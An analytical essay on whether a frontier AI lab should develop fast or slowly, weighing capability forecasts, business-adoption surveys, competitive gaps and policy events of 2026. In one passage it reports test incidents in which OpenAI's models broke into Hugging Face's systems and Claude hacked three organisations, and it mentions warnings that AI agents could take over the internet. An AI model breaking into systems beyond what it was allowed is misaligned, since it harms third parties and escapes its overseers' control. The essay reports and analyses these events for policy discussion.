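# Should an AI lab develop fast or slowly? The two bets, what each costs if it is wrong, and how to hedge

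## The choice of pace and the two scenarios

An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models and sells the use of them. A handful of labs, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), build frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Each of these labs has to decide how quickly to develop more capable models. Such models bring customers, investors and influence, but also dangers that the labs' own leaders describe in strong terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, names loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

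A lab with a fast strategy improves its best models and buys computing capacity for them as quickly as money and engineering allow. A lab with a slow strategy deliberately develops or releases models later than it could, to gain safety, trust or both. A lab has to choose between these strategies before it knows which scenario will occur. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, a lab that held back may no longer matter. If society adopts AI slowly and the public turns against it, a lab that moved fast may face debt, regulatory scrutiny and a bad reputation.

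### Four choices of pace

"Pace" sounds like a single dial, but a lab sets at least four.

Capability research is the work that makes models able to do more. Its largest step is pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. A lab can slow capability research by delaying the next pretraining run or by moving researchers to other work.

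A lab can also use a finished model internally, to write code and run experiments, well before any customer sees it. This matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. A lab that immediately uses each new model to develop the next will move faster than a lab that waits. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

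The public sees a lab's releases, but delaying one does not slow the growth of capabilities, because the lab still has the model and can build on it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes between delaying releases and slowing capabilities. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Earlier that month, OpenAI had revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than the one it was selling, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

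Finally, a lab decides how much compute to buy in advance, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. It has to order much of this before it knows how good its models will be or how many people will pay for them. This is also the hardest choice to reverse, because a lab can quickly change a release date but cannot return a half-built data centre.

A lab can be fast on one of these and slow on another. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and held some advanced models back from general release, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But it kept updating its best products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap”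 on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects inside the company also continued.

The blog Tech Trenches adds the fair complaint that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the pretraining run, so outsiders can't confirm that the company moved it. Outsiders can see when a lab releases a model, but they mostly have to take its word about research and internal use, which limits how much trust it can earn by slowing those down.

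### Short timelines and the marginal lab

The case for speed starts from a timeline, which is a forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive. The most debated milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI defines it a little more narrowly, as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. On a short timeline, AGI is a few years away or less.

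Suppose the timeline is short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the frontier labs in the United States are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a lab leads by three months, a six-week delay gives up about half of that lead. Under ordinary competition, the lab could regain it later. Recursive self-improvement may change this, because the lab with the better model can use it as a better researcher and build the next model sooner. A lead of a few weeks could then grow until no rival can catch up.

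How much the choice of pace matters depends on the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses top experts in every field. If that period lasts many years, a lab that starts late has time to recover. If it lasts months, the labs at the front will decide how the most capable systems behave and who may use them, and governments will negotiate with those labs. A lab that held back will be a marginal lab, too far behind to affect how anyone builds or governs the most capable AI, even if it is careful and solvent.

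Anthropic's leadership has an extra reason to fear that outcome. Its strategy depends on a race to the top, the theory that rivals will copy the safety practices of a careful lab that succeeds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this happens. New recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He thinks the effect is stronger when the careful lab is in the lead, but admits that a lab in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

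The weakest part of this scenario is the claim that a lead compounds, because followers copy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs trail American ones by about six to seven months and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not follow so closely behind. On those figures, following cuts the gap by about half, which is some evidence that falling behind need not be permanent. But the estimate comes from a period before AI did most of the research, and the argument for speed is supposed to apply once it does.

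### Slow uptake and backlash

The case for restraint starts from uptake, the spread of AI into actual work, products and institutions, which can lag behind what the models can do. A model may be able to do an accountant's job long before accounting firms have changed their work, contracts and insurance to allow it. A lab that bought compute for rapid growth has to pay for it in the meantime, whether or not the customers have come.

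Backlash, meaning public, legal or political resistance that raises the cost of developing or deploying AI, is a separate problem. By September 2026 there was plenty of it in the United States. Data centres were unpopular, and with midterm elections 51 days away, legislators had seen that they could gain politically by cracking down, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Opposition to new data centres had become a campaign issue for candidates in both parties, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

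A government can hurt a lab without an AI law. In June 2026 the White House used export control law to ban two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. It feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, The Straits Times).

In a world like this, the slow lab spends less and perhaps has fewer accidents to explain. It is less certain that it also wins more support, because customers, voters and regulators can reward restraint only if they can tell the careful lab from the others. A town that votes down a data centre may not care much whose it is. Investors, at least, did not punish Anthropic for its delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news. They rose about 7%, but the stock was joining a set of global indexes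 that same day, which forces index funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay.

Crossing the two strategies with the two scenarios gives four outcomes.

| | Short timelines, fast progress | Slow uptake and backlash |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast strategy** | The lab stays at the frontier and has a say in what happens there. It may also build something it cannot control. | The lab owes money for compute it cannot fill, and faces regulators and a public that distrust it. |
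| **Slow strategy** | The lab becomes marginal. Its safety practices reach few of the models that matter. | The lab has low costs and a better name, and can speed up once demand arrives. |

Both columns can come true at once, because the left one is about what models can do and the right one is about how people respond. September 2026 looked much like that. OpenAI was releasing what it described as a generational leap toward AGI in the same weeks that members of Congress were asking for an emergency session on AI. Rapid progress may even cause the backlash, since stronger models cause more alarming accidents. A lab in that position loses ground if it holds back and provokes the public if it does not.

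### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

In 2023 an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked labs to pause their largest experiments, but most carried on. Amodei still thinks the proposal "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could have used the pause well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and he compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models had become worth studying, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

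A series of accidents in the summer of 2026 influenced others. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, during a test. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. That month 1,224 AI workers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic backed, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed and complained of a discourse "so filled with doom".

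The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Internet Governance Project, *Colliding AI Governance Narratives*, 2026), rather than asking any lab to stop by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the reason in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back. Unilateral restraint leaves a lab behind rivals that remain free to choose their own pace. A common rule avoids this by limiting the pace of every competing lab.

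In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values and intent. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

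Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He asked for slower progress in capabilities, with outside evaluators inside the labs and limits agreed first among democracies and then globally. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. By evening the heads of four rival labs had endorsed slower development without settling what "slow" meant.

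President Trump refused the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland. The United States was ahead of China, and he wanted to keep it that way. He allowed that some guardrails were possible, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*, but on 14 September he called the whole alarm "a hoax". Beijing also rejected a slowdown. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Amodei and Musk, signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), and none of its four measures limits pace.

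### Whose interest a slowdown serves

Some people doubted the stated motives for the September call. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said it looked like regulatory capture, in which established firms seek rules that hold back newer rivals. He added that the labs faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that any lab frightened of its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. Berkowitz suggested a milder motive, which was that designing their own slowdown might be the labs' only way to avoid a harsher one from Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

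This view has some merit, but the evidence is mixed. Altman said OpenAI would put off its share listing beyond 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. What a lab gives up without a common rule is also better evidence of its motives than whether it asks for one. Asking is weak evidence because a rule would appeal equally to a lab that sincerely fears the technology and to one that wants to freeze its lead.

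Whatever its motives, a lab's interests can differ from the world's. When a careful lab becomes marginal, its owners are certain to lose, but the world loses only if the labs that replace it at the frontier are less careful and the careful lab would have made a difference there. A lab that wins the race keeps much of the profit, while everybody bears the risk of a catastrophe along the way, so a lab that considers only its own finances will accept more risk than is good for the world. If a lab buys too much compute, by contrast, its investors bear most of the loss.

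Amodei argues that for a lab like his the two interests largely coincide, because a careful leader makes the rest of the industry safer. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a lab racing to lead on safety also induces its rivals to race on capabilities. Amodei grants that a lab in second place can also push others to be safer, though less strongly. So for the world, the case for leading depends on whether the extra influence on safety from being first outweighs the extra speed it brings. Amodei offers his recruiting story and Anthropic's track record in support, but neither shows how much leading speeds up rivals. This trade-off matters little to Anthropic's shareholders, who gain from the lead either way.

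## Estimating how fast AI will advance and how fast society will take it up

To judge how likely each scenario is, a lab needs separate estimates of how fast AI capability will advance and how fast society will adopt it. A single forecast of "AI progress" would hide the case in which capability advances quickly but customers are slow to adopt it, so that the cautious lab falls behind and the fast one struggles to pay its bills.

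### Forecasts of capability

Some of the shorter timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its forecasters estimate when there will be an Automated Coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Each forecaster gives a median, the date by which they think an Automated Coder is as likely as not to exist. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had seen coding agents improve faster than they expected.

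At that point the forecast rested on time horizons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how many hours they take a human expert, then finds the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability. Extending the trend in these horizons into the future is difficult. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one parameter, which governs whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33.

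By August the AI Futures Project had come to share this worry and added two more methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the AI companies. In its simplest version, the excess of this factor over 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. The wait is then

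months = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the milestone and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which gives about 21 months, or roughly May 2028.

Nobody knows today's uplift well. METR measured 1.04 to 1.2, but thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey in April. The forecast depends less on this starting value than on the doubling time. The formula gives 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4, while a doubling time of ten months instead of five would push Kokotajlo's date to early 2030. The calculation also assumes that growth continues undisturbed through four more doublings.

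All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

For a lab that fears being left behind, the length of the takeoff after the Automated Coder matters just as much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports the project's October forecasts for this period, counted from the Automated Coder. Across the forecasts, the median ranges from 9 to 18 months and the 90th percentile from 3.6 to 15.5 years. So forecasters who expect a takeoff of about a year also allow a one-in-ten chance that it lasts several years or more.

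These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also thought the model was overconfident, and he lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

A larger and more varied group expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May. The institute's standard for AGI is demanding. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent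 human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, so the overall chance by then is about 20%.

The gap between 2028 and 2050 is partly due to the forecasts using different milestones. An AI can replace programmers and still be a poor lawyer, and it can exist inside a lab long before anyone can buy it at a tolerable price. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap. If an 18-month takeoff follows Kokotajlo's date, AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by around 2030, which is if anything a higher bar of skill than the panel's. Someone with a median of 2050 must therefore think that the Automated Coder is a long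 way off or that the rest will follow slowly.

Recent events suggest that the panel tends to underestimate how fast AI will advance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's unreleased model did so in September 2026. In the spring survey, the experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

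The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction, since it estimates that actual progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. A lab could reasonably move the panel's dates earlier and the project's a little later. But it should not move the panel's dates too far. A computer can check answers in mathematics and coding, so surprises there are weaker evidence about occupations where checking is slow or a matter of opinion.

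Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, while Morning Consult polled 10,980 American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they largely agree about what it can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would.

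Anthropic's staff see models before release, so their view of the trend deserves some weight. But they chose to join a company that expects rapid progress and whose value depends on others expecting it too. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance. Redwood's later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the estimated chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

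### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Short timelines depend on AI speeding up AI development, and much of the evidence for this consists of engineers' impressions of their own productivity. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it directly by testing whether models can choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which is part of what researchers call taste.

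Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended problems from AI development, such as selecting training data. To separate judgement from programming skill, they limited the model under test to describing experiments. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code and reported the results. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and kept the best human attempt at each problem for comparison.

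The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as those experts, so it could reach the same score in less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human's. Among frontier models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

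Final scores, however, show no such acceleration. Ignoring how much compute each model used, they have doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Models have become much quicker at getting to where a good human would end up, but they are not pulling away beyond that point at anything like the same rate. Nor did they invent much. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. (The human experts' submissions had none either, so this is hardly a sign that the models are worse than people.)

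Real research is also messier than these problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, both models they tried became about half as efficient, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The models also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just noise, as the best humans were careful to do. And the benchmark doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, which may matter more than anything else at a frontier lab.

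Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that if their trend held in frontier labs and continued, the median date for superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's model would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it is mainly useful for showing how much such forecasts depend on research taste. The firmer conclusion is that AI can already save a lab compute on well-defined experiments, so a lab that gives its newest model to its own researchers gains some speed. It is still unknown whether that gain will lead to further gains.

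### The argument that uptake will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that society would take decades to absorb AI even if its capabilities advanced quickly. They separate the steps that people lump together as "AI progress": researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. Faster invention does little to speed up the last step, which depends on training, contracts, law and habit.

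Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they swapped a central steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and the layout followed the flow of work, which took about forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that delay is often sensible. Where mistakes can hurt people, as in medicine, users need evidence of reliability that a benchmark cannot supply. Passing the bar exam, for example, does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job. Someone has to gather the evidence in real use, and a more capable model does not shorten the time that takes.

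One objection to the comparison with electricity is that AI needs no new wiring. It reaches anyone with a browser and improves without the customer buying a new machine. A capable enough model could join a firm much as a remote employee does, or do some of the reorganising itself, and new firms built around AI could undercut those that refuse to change. These objections are fair, but they apply better to self-contained desk work than to work like bank lending, where the bank must justify each decision to a regulator.

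A more troubling reply for a lab is that diffusion is slow but this doesn't slow the race. Recursive self-improvement requires only that the labs themselves adopt AI, and they adopt it sooner than anyone. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. The median employee there expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030.

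Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that rapid AI progress in the near term would go with slow uptake, because society would have so little time to adopt it. On this view, if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, governments and most industries outside software will have adopted it only to a limited extent. If that happens in 2035 instead, they will have had a decade to get used to models at least as good as today's.

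Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that researchers also have to learn from the outside world, and that labs will meet the same friction once they run out of problems that can be scored cleanly. Efficiency fell by half when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, which gives this argument some support. But at the measured rate of improvement, three months of progress would make up the loss.

### What businesses report

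Surveys of business AI use disagree widely. US Census Bureau figures published in November 2025 put use at 11% when weighted by employment, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. That was a percentage point lower than before, with a sharp fall among firms of more than 250 people. A survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, conducted for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) between November 2025 and January 2026, put use among American firms at 78%, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026).

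Much of the difference comes from how the surveys word their questions. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks, and a manager may not think drafting emails with AI counts. The NBER survey counts any use of AI technology. The trend is also unclear. Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025. But in Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in the year to January 2026 (Klement, 2026, *High hopes*).

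For a lab that needs demand for its compute, how much a firm uses AI matters more than whether it does. The surveys also agree more closely on how much firms use it. Executives in the NBER survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% did not use it at all. Across the survey, 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29%.

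A later survey found the same pattern. In August 2026, 86% of 2,473 small businesses in the United States used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener than most. Of those that used AI, 93% said it had helped their business. That is compatible with the tiny gains in the NBER figures, because even a large time saving on a task can make little difference to a firm that rarely does it.

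Narayanan and Kapoor would expect figures like these, but their critics might too. The productivity answers cover 2023 to 2025, before the surge in coding agents in early 2026, and even the Census figure is a year old. Gains from a new technology can also start late and then come quickly. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

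The executives expect something similar, forecasting a gain of 1.4% from 2026 to 2028, nearly five times the gain of the previous three years. But 60% expect no gain, so the average reflects high expectations at a minority of firms. The figures are decent evidence that uptake has been slow so far, but only weak evidence that it will take decades.

### An illustrative set of probabilities

To turn all this into probabilities, a lab has to define events it can later check. Here, capability counts as fast if an Automated Coder exists by the end of 2029. Uptake counts as fast if, by the same date, executives in a survey like the NBER's report that AI raised their firms' productivity by at least 3% over three years, about ten times the gain for 2023 to 2025. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and a lab with better information should replace them.

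For capability, 50% is a reasonable starting probability. The AI Futures Project's model gives 70% and Halstead gives 60%, but both assume that nobody slows development. Lifland's median of mid-2030 implies slightly less than 50%, and the larger panel's caution is a reason to go lower still.

The chance of fast uptake depends on how fast capability advances, so we estimate it separately for fast and slow capability growth. Better models give firms more reason to reorganise, but if an Automated Coder arrives in 2028 or 2029, they will have little time to do so. We assume a 40% chance of fast uptake if capability advances fast and a 20% chance if it advances slowly.

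| Illustrative, to the end of 2029 | Fast uptake | Slow uptake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast capability** | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **Slow capability** | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| **Total** | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Fast capability with slow uptake gets 30%, more than the outcome a fast lab hopes for, in which both are fast. These estimates depend heavily on whose forecasts the lab trusts. If it puts the chance of fast capability at 20% and keeps the same assumptions about uptake, fast capability with slow uptake falls to 12% and the outcome in which both are slow rises to 64%. If it puts the chance of fast capability at 75%, those two figures become 45% and 20%.

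Four kinds of evidence should move the estimate for capability:

- Controlled studies of coding uplift. Kokotajlo's inputs imply an uplift of about 10 by the end of 2027, so a careful measurement below 3 at that point would be a strong reason to lower the estimate.
- Final scores on tests like TasteVal. If they began to double every few months, as compute efficiency does now, the estimate should rise. If efficiency levelled off as well, it should fall.
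- Original research. Models that regularly devise new methods, or do as well without a clear scoring rule as with one, would remove the best current reasons for doubt.
- Limits on development. A binding slowdown would lower the estimate directly, because the short forecasts assume there is none.

If the Automated Coder arrives late, the lab should also expect a longer takeoff. Forethought points out that whatever makes each improvement harder to achieve will both delay the takeoff and slow it once it begins.

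The estimate for uptake should respond to different things:

- The Census Bureau's figures for large firms. A sustained rise should raise the estimate, and another year without growth should lower it.
- The depth of use. If the share of small businesses with full integration doubled from 15% within a year, that would be a strong sign of faster uptake.
- Reported productivity. If nine firms in ten still see no effect in a survey covering 2026 and 2027, even the executives' modest 1.4% will look out of reach.
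- Public hostility, where it leads to rules or contracts that keep AI out of particular jobs.

A rise in the share of firms that merely use AI should change the estimate very little, because most firms in the NBER survey already used it and saw no effect on their productivity.

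## What fast progress would do to a cautious lab

If AI advances quickly, a delay of weeks or months matters to a lab only if it turns into a lasting loss of position. In the usual account, the lab's models fall behind, so it earns less, buys less compute, and loses its best researchers. The gap then widens by itself once AI does most of the research. The evidence for these steps is uneven, and how fast they happen depends on how close together the labs are when one slows down.

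### How far apart the labs are

Amodei's remark that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart fits the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The top model then changed 17 times. The median model led for about seven weeks, and after GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led longest, for just over three months. A lab can lead for longer than any one of its models, since its next model sometimes replaces its last one at the top. Still, a six-week delay is nearly as long as the median model's time in first place.

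The gap between the leading AI labs and the rest may have widened by the autumn of 2026. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that other labs will find it hard to catch up. He cites revenues, benchmark scores and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. If he is right, the labs in third place and below have already fallen behind without having chosen to be cautious.

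The gap to China is larger. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

Other estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares closed models with open ones, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to public questions, perhaps unintentionally, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that an American government study found a similar gap. ChinaTalk would add two months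 to Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI dates models by public release, and Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months before releasing their best models.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* explains that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. But a small difference in score can take months to make up. On the Epoch index, the best open models have averaged 8 points behind the closed ones since January 2026. That is only about 5% of a frontier model's score, yet Epoch AI equates it to four months of progress.

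The gap also changes over time. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated earlier in 2026 that Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese labs to rent advanced chips abroad and American labs have made their models harder to copy.

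A cautious American lab that slips by two months would therefore probably still be ahead of every Chinese lab, but at least one American rival would have passed it.

### From weaker models to a widening gap

A lab that delays one step of training by six weeks may lose less than six weeks overall if it uses the computing time for other steps. When Anthropic put off its pretraining run, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubted the company's sincerity and suspected it would spend the computing time on later stages of training, which improve a model it already has.

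There is good evidence that weaker models lead to lower revenue. Epoch AI notes that frontier models' leads are so small that a company would struggle to keep its market advantage if its models stopped improving. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, were open. Yet closed providers had taken 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The figures are hard to combine because they come from different years, but they suggest that a lab a few months behind would find it easier to keep its users than to maintain its prices.

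A cautious lab that fell behind would also face competition from cheaper models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If the cautious lab no longer offers the best model, its customers may see little reason to pay more than the Chinese models cost. But some customers will stay for security, reliability or software they have already built around the model, and a lab inside a large profitable company, like Google DeepMind, can lose AI revenue for years without running out of money.

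Lower revenue would eventually mean less compute, but capability falls much more slowly than compute. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. On that rough basis, a lab with half its rival's compute would end up about three months behind, which is bad but not fatal. Labs also order compute long in advance, so a fall in revenue this year mostly affects what a lab can train a year or two from now.

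It is harder to predict whether researchers would leave. They like to work on the best models, and much of their pay is in shares that lose value if the lab does. But Amodei's recruiting story suggests that a careful lab attracts people who value caution, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it was being reckless. A lab that slowed down might therefore lose some of its capabilities researchers but find it easier to keep its safety researchers. The loss would matter mainly if the lab needed to speed up again.

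The last step matters most, and the evidence for it is the newest. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. When progress is faster, a lab that stays the same number of months behind is further behind in capability. Epoch AI's gap of 8 points, which takes four months to close at the present pace, is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If everyone progressed four times as fast and the follower stayed four months behind, the gap would be 32 points, or about four times that difference.

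The delay itself will grow only if the leader's better AI also makes its research faster than the follower's. How much faster depends on the work that AI cannot speed up. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports that Anthropic has already met one such limit: when AI began to write more of the company's code, the people who had to review it became a bottleneck. Anthropic related this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which can be written as

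speed-up = 1 / [h + (1 − h) / a]

where h is the share of the original work that AI cannot speed up and a is how many times faster it makes the rest. Suppose the follower's AI makes that remaining work 10 times as fast and the leader's makes it 20 times as fast.

| Share of work AI cannot speed up | Follower's research speed | Leader's research speed | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6× | 4.2× | 17% |
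| 5% | 6.9× | 10.3× | 49% |
| 2% | 8.5× | 14.5× | 71% |
| None | 10× | 20× | 100% |

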